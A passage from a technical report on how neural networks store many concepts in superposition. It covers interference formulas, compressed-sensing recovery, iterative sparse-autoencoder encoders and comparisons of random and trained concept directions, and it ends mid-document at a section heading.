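$$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2}\,\big[\Phi(x+s)\big]^{m-1}\,dx$$

The variable $x$ is the amount, in standard deviations, by which interference raises or lowers the right symbol's reading. The first factor, the bell curve, weights each $x$ by how likely it is. The right symbol's reading is $x+s$, and the cumulative Gaussian $\Phi(x+s)$ is the probability that a particular wrong symbol's reading is lower. All $m-1$ wrong symbols must have lower readings, and the theory treats their readings as independent, so this probability is raised to the power $m-1$. When $s = 0$, the formula gives $1/m$,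 the accuracy of random guessing.

The table gives its values for 1,000 dimensions and an alphabet of 1,000. The last column uses Frady and colleagues' measure of recovered information, which allows for retrieval errors.

| Vectors in the sum | Standard deviation of interference | Each item correct | All items correct | Bits recovered per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 0.20 |
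| 30 | 0.17 | 99.1% | 76% | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 88% | 0.1% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 47% | practically never | 0.37 |

About one retrieval in 5,000 fails with 20 vectors and one in eight with 50, although the interference grows by a factor of only 1.6. Failures rise so steeply because the right symbol's reading must exceed the highest of 999 wrong readings, which is usually about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. With 20 vectors, that highest wrong reading is about 0.46, far below the right symbol's typical reading of 1. With 50, it is about 0.72, and interference pushes the right symbol's reading below that fairly often.

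Only the ratio $d/k$ matters, so 500 vectors in 10,000 dimensions give the same 88 percent. For a small error rate $\varepsilon$, Frady and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{d}{k} \approx 4\ln\frac{m-1}{2\varepsilon}$$

For 1,000 symbols and a 1 percent error rate, this gives 43 dimensions per stored item. The approximation overestimates the requirement, since the integral gives about 33. The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of symbols, so going from a thousand symbols to a million adds about 28 dimensions per item.

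### How well the formula matched simulation

The simulated accuracies in the 2018 paper match the theoretical curves across a range of dimensions, alphabet sizes and sequence lengths. Frady and colleagues simulated Plate's model, a version of it with complex numbers, the model with 1s and −1s, and one with random matrices for binding. The formula doesn't depend on how the random entries are distributed, and for longer sequences the simulated accuracy didn't either. Accuracy stayed the same even when most entries of every symbol vector were set to zero, until some vectors were all zeros. For short sequences the distribution matters a little. With entries of 1 and −1, the right item's reading has interference from $k-1$ vectors, while with Gaussian entries the vector's own length also varies, which adds as much variance as two more items.

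Kleyko and colleagues repeated the comparison for three models with only 256 dimensions and 64 symbols, and again found close agreement. Plate had shown in 1993 that the number of retrievable items grows in proportion to the dimension, but his estimate of at least 0.16 bits per neuron was too low. Frady and colleagues obtained about 0.5 for large alphabets. Their maximum occurs at loads where a noticeable share of the retrieved items is wrong, as in the table, and Plate's approximation does not hold at those loads. His analysis also counted a retrieval as a failure whenever a wrong item crossed a fixed threshold, even if the right item had a higher reading. According to the survey by Kleyko and colleagues, decoders that do more than compare the sum with each item separately have since reached 1.4 bits per neuron.

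Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, a forerunner of the 2018 paper, trained a network to learn its encoding and decoding on the same task, and it did no better than the models with random vectors. This is not very surprising, because the sequences were random and had no regularities to exploit. The 2018 paper also tested the best possible linear readout, which adjusts each readout direction to cancel interference. It helped a great deal when the number of separate values to store, counting every symbol at every position, was no larger than the number of dimensions. Above that it had little effect, which fits Kohonen's condition of 1973.

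All of this agreement is for random vectors generated by a computer. It confirms the Gaussian approximation and the treatment of the competing readings as independent, but it is not evidence that directions in a trained network behave the same way.

### Thresholds and perfect retrieval

Picking the largest reading works when each position holds exactly one symbol. Someone reading an unordered set, or the active concepts in an activation vector, usually doesn't know how many items to expect and has the harder task of comparing every reading with a threshold. With 20 vectors from an alphabet of 1,000 in 1,000 dimensions, as before, and a threshold of ½, each absent item has only about one chance in 5,000 of being counted as present. Because there are 980 absent items, about 18 percent of sums still produce at least one false alarm. With 50 vectors, there are about 12 false alarms per sum. Raising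 the threshold to 0.7 cuts them to about one, but then the decoder misses about four of the 50 items present.

Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, proved when a threshold of ½ makes no mistakes at all. One of their theorems covers every set of up to $k$ items and requires the coherence $\mu$ to be below $1/(2k)$. The interference in any reading is then below ½, so present items stay above the threshold and absent ones below it. By the union bound on coherence, $m$ random vectors meet the condition with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

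$$d \ge 8k^2\left(2\ln m + \ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

For 20 items out of 1,000 and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 59,000 dimensions.

A second theorem concerns one set, chosen before anyone draws the vectors. It bounds the whole interference sum instead of multiplying the worst overlap by $k$, so the random signs count. For vectors of 1s and −1s, scaled to length one, the chance that the interference in any of the $m$ readings reaches ½ is at most $2m\,e^{-d/8k}$. It is therefore enough to have

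$$d \ge 8k\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

or about 1,950 dimensions in the same example. The Gaussian estimate is about 1,450, so the bound is not very wasteful.

Making every set of 20 readable, rather than almost every set, raises the required number of dimensions by a factor of 30, from 1,950 to 59,000. At 1,950 dimensions, unreadable sets are rare but easy to construct. Leaving out any one item and adding up the 20 others that overlap it most produces such a set. Out of 999 random vectors, the top 20 have an average overlap of about 0.055 with the chosen one, so the absent item's reading is about 1.1, higher than the typical reading of an item that is present. A random choice almost never produces such a set, so only a guarantee for every input has to cover them, which limits that guarantee to roughly $\sqrt d$ items.

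Noise from other sources also does more harm when it lines up with an item's vector than when its direction is random. Thomas and colleagues prove that the threshold still works if $k\mu$ plus the noise's largest projection onto any item vector stays below ½. Noise that points along one item's vector can therefore cause an error when it is about half as long as that vector. Random noise spreads over all dimensions and adds little to any one reading, so in 10,000 dimensions the decoder can tolerate noise several times longer than an item's vector if $k\mu$ is well below ½.

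### What the calculation assumes

The people who built these memories drew the vectors themselves, so they could make sure the conditions for the $d/k$ ratio held. Those conditions may not hold in a trained network.

- **Independent directions.** The cross products average zero only if knowing one overlap says nothing about the sign of the next. Small overlaps are not enough: those of the simplex are tiny but all negative, so they never cancel. The condition can fail even in an artificial memory. Repeated shuffling eventually returns the entries to their original order, and for very long sequences Frady and colleagues warn that their formula becomes too optimistic.

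- **Similar strengths.** If item $j$ has strength $f_j$, its contribution to the variance is $f_j^2/d$, and the power ratio for item $i$ becomes $d f_i^2/\sum_{j\ne i} f_j^2$. One item of strength 5 interferes as much as 25 items of strength 1. A weak item among strong ones can be unreadable even when $k$ is small.

- **Activity unrelated to geometry.** Which items occur together must not depend on the angles between their vectors. The unreadable sets of 20 violate only this condition. Their vectors are random and their strengths equal, but the choice of items follows the overlaps, and the interference comes out about ten times its usual size. In a language model, related concepts may both occur together and have similar directions, which would push the interference the same way on input after input.

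## Recovering sparse signals with more than one projection, from 2004

Interference is fully determined by the overlaps between concept directions and the other concepts' strengths, though this report has so far treated it as noise. The overlaps are fixed once the directions are, and a decoder has to estimate the strengths anyway. If it knew them, it could subtract the interference exactly. Compressed sensing, a theory that took shape from 2004 on, shows that solving for all the strengths together often recovers them without error if few of them are nonzero.

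### The recovery problem

The concept directions are the columns of a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, so $h = Wf$, where $f$ is the list of strengths. The task is to find $f$ from $h$ and $W$. With $d$ equations and more than $d$ unknowns, infinitely many lists fit, and we want one with at most $k$ nonzero entries.

Suppose that two such lists, $f$ and $f'$, produce the same activation vector. Then $W(f-f')=0$, and $f-f'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. So the sparse answer is unique as long as no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions, with nonzero weights, adds up to zero. Random directions meet this condition easily. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, point out that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough, which means 41 for 20 active concepts. Finding the answer is harder. Searching through every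 set of 20 out of 1,000 concepts would mean trying about $3\times10^{41}$ sets.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, proved that an easier problem often has the same solution. The easier problem is to find the list with the smallest sum of absolute strengths, $|f_1|+\dots+|f_m|$, among all lists that satisfy $Wf=h$. This is called $\ell_1$-minimisation or basis pursuit, and standard linear-programming software solves it quickly.

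A small example shows why it favours sparse answers. Take $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(0,1)$ and $w_3=(0.6,0.8)$, and let $h=(0.6,0.8)$. Concept 3 alone gives $h$ with a strength of 1, so the sum is 1. Concepts 1 and 2 together also give $h$, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 and a sum of 1.4. Each direction has length 1, so the sum is the length of the path from the origin to $h$ made by laying the scaled directions end to end. The straight path, which uses only concept 3, is the shortest. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so all three concepts appear active.

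With several active concepts, the shortest path is no longer automatically the sparse one. Candes and Tao's condition for it is the restricted isometry property. The constant $\delta_s$ is the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_s)\,\|f\|^2 \le \|Wf\|^2 \le (1+\delta_s)\,\|f\|^2$$

holds for every $f$ with at most $s$ nonzero entries. If $\delta_s$ is small, every set of $s$ directions behaves almost like a perpendicular set, even though the full collection cannot. If $\delta_{2k}<1$, the sparse answer is unique, because the difference between two candidates cannot shrink to zero. A somewhat stricter condition makes $\ell_1$-minimisation find it. In the form that Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, quotes from later work by Candès, $\delta_{2k}<\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$ is enough. This is an every-input guarantee, with no probability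 in it once $W$ is fixed.

### Why $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough

Random matrices have the property when $d$ is at least a constant times $k\ln(m/k)$. The proof extends the argument behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A random $W$ distorts the squared length of a single fixed $f$ by more than the tolerance with probability at most $2e^{-cd}$, where $c$ depends on the tolerance.

A fixed set of $s$ concepts has infinitely many possible combinations of strengths, so the union bound does not apply directly, but a finite net of points can come close to all of them. *Unraveling the Veil of Subspace RIP Through Near-Isometry on Subspaces* (2019) uses the standard result that $(1+2/\varepsilon)^s$ points are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of every unit vector. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, that is $5^s$ points. Because $W$ is linear, if it preserves lengths well at all of these points,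 it also preserves them, slightly less well, in between.

Finally, repeat this for every set. There are at most $(em/s)^s$ sets of $s$ concepts, so

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 2\left(\frac{5em}{s}\right)^{s} e^{-cd}$$

which is tiny once $d$ is well above $(s/c)\ln(5em/s)$. The number of sets is astronomical, but only its logarithm matters, and that grows roughly in proportion to $s$. *Reconstruction from anisotropic random measurements* (2011) uses the same scheme, one net per set and then a union bound, for measurements whose entries are correlated. Nor can a cleverer choice of directions do much better: Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, cite a lower bound of the same form for any matrix that allows recovery with comparable error guarantees.

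Older guarantees for $\ell_1$-minimisation used only the coherence $\mu$. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, quote one that covers up to $(1/\mu+1)/4$ active concepts. When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the Welch bound keeps $\mu$ from falling much below $1/\sqrt d$, so such a guarantee covers at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt d$ active concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, it covers at most 16 however the directions are arranged, and two for a million random directions.

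Like the coherence bound on a single reading, the certificate assumes that every pair of active concepts has the largest overlap in the collection and that no overlaps cancel. For 40 directions with a coherence of 0.11, it allows the squared length of a combination to change by up to 430 percent, which is too loose to be useful. Restricted isometry measures the length of the whole combination, so overlaps with opposite signs can cancel. For a typical set of 40 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared length changes by at most about 21 percent.

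### Recovery under noise

An activation vector also contains the residual $\xi$, so $h$ is rarely an exact combination of a few directions. If the residual has length at most $\eta$, the decoder can choose the list $f$ with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among those for which $Wf$ lies within $\eta$ of $h$. Candes, Romberg and Tao proved that the error in $f$ is then at most a constant times $\eta$, and the constant is about 8.8 when $\delta_{4k}=1/5$. No decoder can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise, because even one that was given the active concepts and only had to fit their strengths would have an error of about $\eta$.

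The theorem also covers lists that are only approximately sparse, with an extra term for the concepts beyond the $k$ strongest. It bounds the error, but the bound can be large. Suppose 32 concepts have strength 1 and 10,000 more have strength 0.01, all with random directions. The strong ones add up to a vector of length about 5.7, and the weak ones to a vector of length about 1. If the weak ones are treated as noise, an error of up to 8.8 times the noise could be larger than the signal. The guarantee is therefore not useful here, although $\ell_1$-minimisation usually does far better in practice.

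### The phase transition

The early proofs gave the right scaling but very poor constants. When $d=m/2$, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only if at most 0.023 percent of all concepts were active. In their experiments, recovery worked with up to about 17 percent active.

Donoho and Tanner used geometry to close most of this gap. The lists $f$ whose absolute strengths add up to at most 1 form a many-dimensional version of an octahedron, with two corners for each concept, one for each sign. Multiplying by $W$ flattens this shape from $m$ dimensions into $d$. Each pattern of active concepts and signs corresponds to a face, and $\ell_1$-minimisation recovers the pattern if its face is still on the surface after the flattening. If the face ends up inside, another list maps to the same point with a smaller sum of absolute strengths. The success rate is therefore the fraction of faces that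 stay on the surface.

For large random matrices, this fraction jumps from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $k/d$ crosses a threshold that depends only on $d/m$. At $d/m=\tfrac12$ the threshold is 0.385, so with 1,000 concepts in 500 dimensions, $\ell_1$-minimisation recovers almost every pattern of up to about 190 active concepts. If all strengths are non-negative and the decoder uses this fact, the threshold rises to 0.558. With strengths of either sign, recovery of every pattern is guaranteed only up to $k/d=0.089$, or about 44 active concepts.

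When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the requirements become

$$d \gtrsim 2k\ln\frac{m}{d}\quad\text{(typical patterns)},\qquad d \gtrsim 2e\,k\ln\frac{m}{d\sqrt\pi}\quad\text{(every pattern)}$$

With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, $\ell_1$-minimisation can recover about 370 active concepts for typical patterns and at most about 150 for every pattern. These limits differ by a factor of about $e$, a much smaller gap than for single projections. $\ell_1$-minimisation also needs far fewer dimensions than single projections at small sizes. Picking out 20 of 1,000 concepts by applying a threshold to single projections took about 1,450 dimensions, while $\ell_1$-minimisation succeeds about half the time with around 100 and almost always with somewhat more.

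The constants matter when people apply the scaling to language models. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give about 920 dimensions as the requirement for 100 active concepts out of a million, which is $k\ln(m/k)$ with no constant in front. Donoho and Tanner's formulas give about 1,300 for typical patterns and at least 2,900 for every pattern. Both figures still fit within a width of 4,096. In contrast, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that guaranteeing one fixed linear readout works on every input requires a width that grows nearly as $k^2$.

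The theorems assume Gaussian matrices. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, ran 2,948,000 optimisations to test eight other kinds, including matrices of zeros and ones and randomly chosen rows of a Fourier-type matrix. The thresholds fell on the same curves as for Gaussian matrices, apart from small differences that faded as the problems grew. The zone between success and failure narrowed in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. So the directions need not be uniformly random for the formulas to work. But the researchers designed all of these matrices and chose the active entries at random, and a trained network could violate both conditions. Which matrices share the curves remained an open problem.

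The same scaling appears in at least one trained system. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important concepts. The network left some concepts out entirely unless its width exceeded a critical value, which grew like $k\ln(m/k)$, where $k$ is the average number of active concepts. The network reads out each concept with one projection and a ReLU, and training minimises average error, so the result concerns when representing every concept lowers that error and does not show exact recovery.

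### Subtracting and projecting again

Linear programming solves for all $m$ strengths at once. Two simpler methods reach similar answers by repeating the ordinary projection, and both are easy to build into a neural network.

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, keeps track of the part of $h$ that it has not yet explained. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the steps:

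1. Start with the unexplained part equal to $h$ and every strength at zero.
2. Project the unexplained part onto all $m$ directions and pick the largest reading.
3. Add that reading to the concept's strength, and subtract the reading times the concept's direction from the unexplained part.
4. Go back to step 2, until the unexplained part is small or the allowed number of steps is used up.

After each subtraction the unexplained part is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so that concept no longer interferes with the next readings.

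Suppose concept 1 is active at strength 5 and concept 2 at strength 1. Their directions overlap by 0.2. Concept 3 is absent, but its direction overlaps that of concept 1 by 0.6 and is perpendicular to that of concept 2. (Other concepts may exist, but their readings are too small to matter here.)

| Projection | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | What matching pursuit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
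| First | 5.20 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Subtracts 5.20 of concept 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.96 | −0.12 | Subtracts 0.96 of concept 2 |
| Third | −0.19 | 0 | −0.12 | Lowers concept 1 to 5.01 |

A decoder that stopped after the first projection and kept the two largest readings would report concepts 1 and 3. Concept 3 is absent, but interference from concept 1 alone makes its reading higher than that of the weak concept that is present. Once that interference is removed, concept 3's reading drops to almost zero. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a common variant, refits all the chosen strengths after each step and would recover the exact values, 5 and 1, after two steps.

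Matching pursuit depends on its first choice being right. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions and are both active at strength 1, while concept 3 is absent but its direction lies between theirs and has an overlap of 0.7 with each. The readings are 1, 1 and 1.4, so matching pursuit picks concept 3 first. Later steps can adjust the strength it assigns to concept 3 but rarely return it to exactly zero.

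Iterative hard thresholding can drop a concept that it chose earlier. It updates all the strengths together:

$$f \leftarrow H_k\!\left(f + W^{\top}(h - Wf)\right)$$

Here $h-Wf$ is the unexplained part, $W^\top$ projects it onto every direction, and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest strengths in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If every strength starts at zero, the first pass is just one projection and a threshold. With $k=2$, the first example runs as follows:

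| Pass | Strengths before thresholding | Strengths kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.20, 2.00, 3.00 | 5.20, 0, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.40, 0.96, −0.12 | 3.40, 0.96, 0 |
| 3 | 5.01, 1.32, 0.96 | 5.01, 1.32, 0 |
| 4 | 4.94, 1.00, 0.00 | 4.94, 1.00, 0 |

The first pass makes the wrong choice and the second corrects it. Blumensath and Davies proved that if $\delta_{3k}$, the restricted isometry constant for sets of $3k$ directions, is below 1/15, the bound on the error halves at every pass, down to a floor of four times the length of the noise. Without noise, ten passes therefore bring the error below a thousandth of the signal's length. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions fail this condition even for $k=1$, because the pair that overlaps most has an overlap of about 0.11. The example above also fails it by a wide margin, but still converges.

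### Sparse autoencoders that project more than once

The usual sparse autoencoder makes one projection and applies one threshold, like the first pass in the table. Its readout directions are learned but don't change with the input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the encoder as an approximate shortcut for solving the sparse recovery problem, and uses the term "amortisation gap" for the loss in quality compared with the best sparse solution.

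Vompa's IHT-SAE is meant to narrow the gap. It starts with a TopK autoencoder, whose encoder keeps the $k$ largest readings, and adds a fixed number of refinement passes. Each pass reconstructs the activation vector and projects the error back onto the learned concept directions. It then multiplies the result by a learned step size, adds it to the strengths and again keeps the top $k$. Vompa compares IHT-SAE with MP-SAE, an earlier autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit. MP-SAE works best with one step per active concept, so its user has to guess how many concepts are active, whereas the number of passes in IHT-SAE can be chosen separately.

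Vompa trained both on one layer of CLIP, an image model, and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active concepts and four times as many directions as dimensions. Added loss is the rise in the model's cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. With the original activations, the loss was 1.70 for CLIP and 1.98 for Qwen.

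| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen, variance explained | Qwen, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one projection | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 passes | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 passes | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 passes | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

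On CLIP, any kind of repeated projection roughly halved the added loss, and the differences among the better encoders are about as large as the variation between training runs. On Qwen, matching pursuit cut it by more than half, while 8 or 16 passes of hard thresholding made it worse than a single projection. (Sixteen passes cost about as much computation as MP-SAE's 32 steps.)

Vompa attributes the difference to how unequal the strengths are. In the language model, a few are enormous and the rest fall off steeply, as in the example with strengths 5 and 1, so subtracting the largest first keeps it from distorting the others. CLIP's strengths are more even, so the order matters less. This explanation fits the theory, in which orthogonal matching pursuit has the advantage when each strength is at most a fixed fraction of the next larger one. But the evidence comes from one layer in each of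 two models that also differ in many other ways. The few enormous strengths would also explain why variance explained barely changes on Qwen, because a reconstruction that captures them accounts for nearly all of the variance, even if it gets the rest wrong.

Better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful concepts, either. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that MP-SAEs reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B better than one-pass autoencoders did, but a classifier using a few MP-SAE outputs detected known concepts less well. MP-SAEs also took much longer to train.

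### Unknown directions and patterns that collide

All the recovery theorems assume that $W$ is known. For a trained network, $W$ first has to be learned from activations, and this seems to be the harder step. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the two steps separately on synthetic data with known directions. FISTA, an iterative solver for a version of $\ell_1$-minimisation, recovered the strengths almost perfectly from the true directions at every size they tried, even for concept combinations absent from the training data. It did not reach this accuracy with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of them were substantially wrong. Using FISTA while learning the directions helped at small sizes but failed at large ones.

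Their results on real activations are more encouraging. On Gemma-2-2B, solving for each input separately with learned directions beat TopK autoencoders on all eight concept-detection datasets. However, because the true directions are unknown, this cannot show that the learned ones are right.

Even with the right directions, nobody can check the restricted isometry property of a large matrix in general, as Blumensath and Davies note. Random matrices have it with high probability, but it is not guaranteed for a network's directions. Showing that the property fails is easier. For two directions of length one, $\delta_2$ is the absolute value of their overlap, so if a single pair has an absolute overlap above 0.41, the guarantee based on $\delta_{2k}$ does not apply for any $k$. Recovery may still work well on inputs that don't activate that pair, which may be most inputs.

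More computation cannot distinguish two patterns that produce exactly the same activation vector, as the empty input and the three equal concepts at 120 degrees do. Shi and colleagues point out that this matters only if both patterns can occur. If one never does, a decoder that rules it out can still give the right answer. When the activation vectors differ, the closer they are, the smaller the residual needed to confuse them. Two concepts whose directions overlap by 0.9 produce activation vectors only 0.45 apart when each is active alone at strength 1, so a residual of length 0.23 in the wrong direction is enough to make even the best decoder confuse them.

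## Random directions compared with those of trained networks, from 2013

The formulas for interference assume random directions, but training doesn't choose directions at random. How well the formulas apply to a trained network depends on how closely its directions resemble random ones. The first comparisons were made on image classifiers.

### Single neurons and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most activated each neuron in a layer of a trained classifier. A neuron's activation is the projection of the layer's activation vector onto that neuron's axis, so they could also collect the images with the largest projections onto random directions. They did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs. The images collected for a neuron or for a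 random direction seemed to have something in common. For example, one random direction in the digit network picked out images with a round stroke at the top. They concluded that the meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

The evidence for this was weak. They judged the lists by eye and gave no counts. Some of their descriptions also contain an "or", such as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", which fits a good share of digits.

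In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that a network's neurons detect, where earlier work had judged neurons by eye. They assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing particular colours, textures, parts and objects, about 1,200 concepts in total. For each neuron, they marked the image locations where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and compared these with the labelled regions. If the overlap was more than 4 percent of the total area covered by the two, the neuron counted as a detector of that concept. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one AlexNet layer, which replaces the neuron axes with 256 random perpendicular directions. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could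 undo it, so the drop comes entirely from the choice of axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in two further networks.

One explanation for why the neuron axes are special is that an activation function such as the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it affects those axes differently from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Where there is no activation function, the activations can be rotated and the weights adjusted to match without changing what the network computes, so no set of axes is favoured over another. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) supports this explanation. In two image networks, rotation did not reduce the number of interpretable neurons at places without an activation function, although there were far fewer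 of them to begin with.

The rotation result shows that concept directions in AlexNet are not random relative to the neurons, but not how much the directions interfere with each other, because a rotation leaves the angles between them unchanged.

### Coherent patterns along random directions in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues revisited Szegedy's comparison, using a language model and a better design. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and represented each sentence by a 768-dimensional vector from its last layer. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random.

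| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

Random directions did as well as neurons, as expected for a layer output without an activation function. But the patterns changed with the dataset. For one neuron, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with a date, and in novels they described someone taking out an object. On average, each neuron had 2.5 patterns across the four datasets.

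Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two properties of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences that project furthest onto a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. Sentences with similar meanings also have similar vectors, so the neighbours of the sentence that projects furthest project almost as far. Either property can produce a coherent list even if no concept grows steadily stronger along the direction. Within a single dataset, though, they found that a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's axis for about a quarter of the word and neuron pairs they checked. For novels and Wikipedia passages together, that share was 7 percent.

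The coherent lists are evidence against the simplest random-direction model. Suppose that 1,000 concepts have random directions, that each sentence contains about 20 of them at equal strength, and that concepts occur independently. Then only about two of the ten sentences, out of 200,000, that project furthest onto a random direction would contain the concept best aligned with it. The annotators' patterns covered about seven of the ten. The comparison is rough because some of their patterns were broad, such as quoted speech, but a gap of that size suggests that concepts in BERT occur together in clusters, or that a few of them are much stronger than the rest. Either would violate the conditions under which interference has a variance of $k/d$.

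### Regular shapes in toy networks

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022 made it possible to look at the concept directions themselves, because the researchers had chosen the concepts. The network adds up the directions of the active concepts to get an activation vector $h$, and then estimates each strength with the same direction and a learned constant $b_i$:

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

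Training adjusts the directions, including their lengths, and the constants to make the squared error small, with more weight on the more important concepts.

The pentagon formed by five sparse concepts in two dimensions shows how a negative constant removes small interference. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a single active concept of strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 for each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes the false readings, but it also lowers the true reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by making every direction 20 percent longer. All dot products then grow by a factor of 1.45, and the constant becomes −0.45. The table gives the estimates with these values.

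| Active concepts | Estimates for concepts 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 at strength ½ | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 at strength ¼ | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) at strength 1 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) at strength 1 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

Weak signals shrink or vanish along with the interference. The last row shows the worst failure. The directions of concepts 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points in the direction of concept 2, so the network misses both active concepts and detects one that is absent. If each concept is absent 90 percent of the time, any given pair is active together on only 1 percent of inputs, so this mistake adds little to the network's average error.

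Other toy networks produced opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, none of which look like random draws. Among five random directions in a plane, the closest two are only about 14 degrees apart on average and overlap by 0.97, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. With very few dimensions, a good arrangement therefore has much less overlap than a random one. In thousands of dimensions, with $m$ far larger than $d$, a good arrangement lowers the mean squared overlap much less, because random directions are already close to the minimum.

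In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained larger versions with up to 10,240 concepts, some much more frequent than others. They controlled how many concepts a network represented by changing a term in the training rule that pulls the lengths of the directions towards zero or towards one. When the network represented nearly all of them, the frequent concepts had slightly longer directions, and the mean squared overlap among those directions matched the square of the Welch bound. They found this arrangement much closer to an equiangular tight frame than the random one at the start of training. The rarer concepts had shorter directions and larger overlaps. Interference in the toy networks therefore fell more on the rarer concepts, where it adds less to the average error, whereas random directions would have spread it evenly.

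### Overlaps in the output matrices of language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concept directions, so measurements in real models use substitutes. Liu and colleagues used the output matrix, which has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The model projects its final activation vector onto every row to score the next token, so the rows are readout directions that the model uses. They scaled every row to length one and averaged the squared overlaps between rows in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average fell roughly as $1/d$.

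Random directions would give this result, and the best possible arrangement would give nearly the same one. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible mean squared overlap is only 8 percent below the random value, a difference that a rough fit across models cannot detect. The result therefore rules out severe crowding that does not lessen as width increases, but it can't distinguish random directions from carefully arranged ones. It is also of little use for estimating the few largest overlaps, since these hardly affect an average over a billion pairs.

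Liu and colleagues go on to connect overlap with performance. When one concept is active, its interference in another concept's reading is their overlap, so the squared error should fall as $1/d$ too. In their toy networks it did, across a wide range of concept frequencies, as long as the network represented nearly everything. For the language models they fitted

$$\text{loss} = \frac{C}{d^{\,\alpha}} + \text{constant}$$

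where the constant covers whatever does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent was $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. They obtained $0.88 \pm 0.06$ from the published scaling law of the Chinchilla models. Both values are near 1 but a little below it.

The exponent is weaker evidence than the overlaps. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and part of the loss must come from what the layers compute rather than from their limited width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. If so, the exponent would be near 1 even though interference causes only part of the loss.

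### Overlaps among input embeddings

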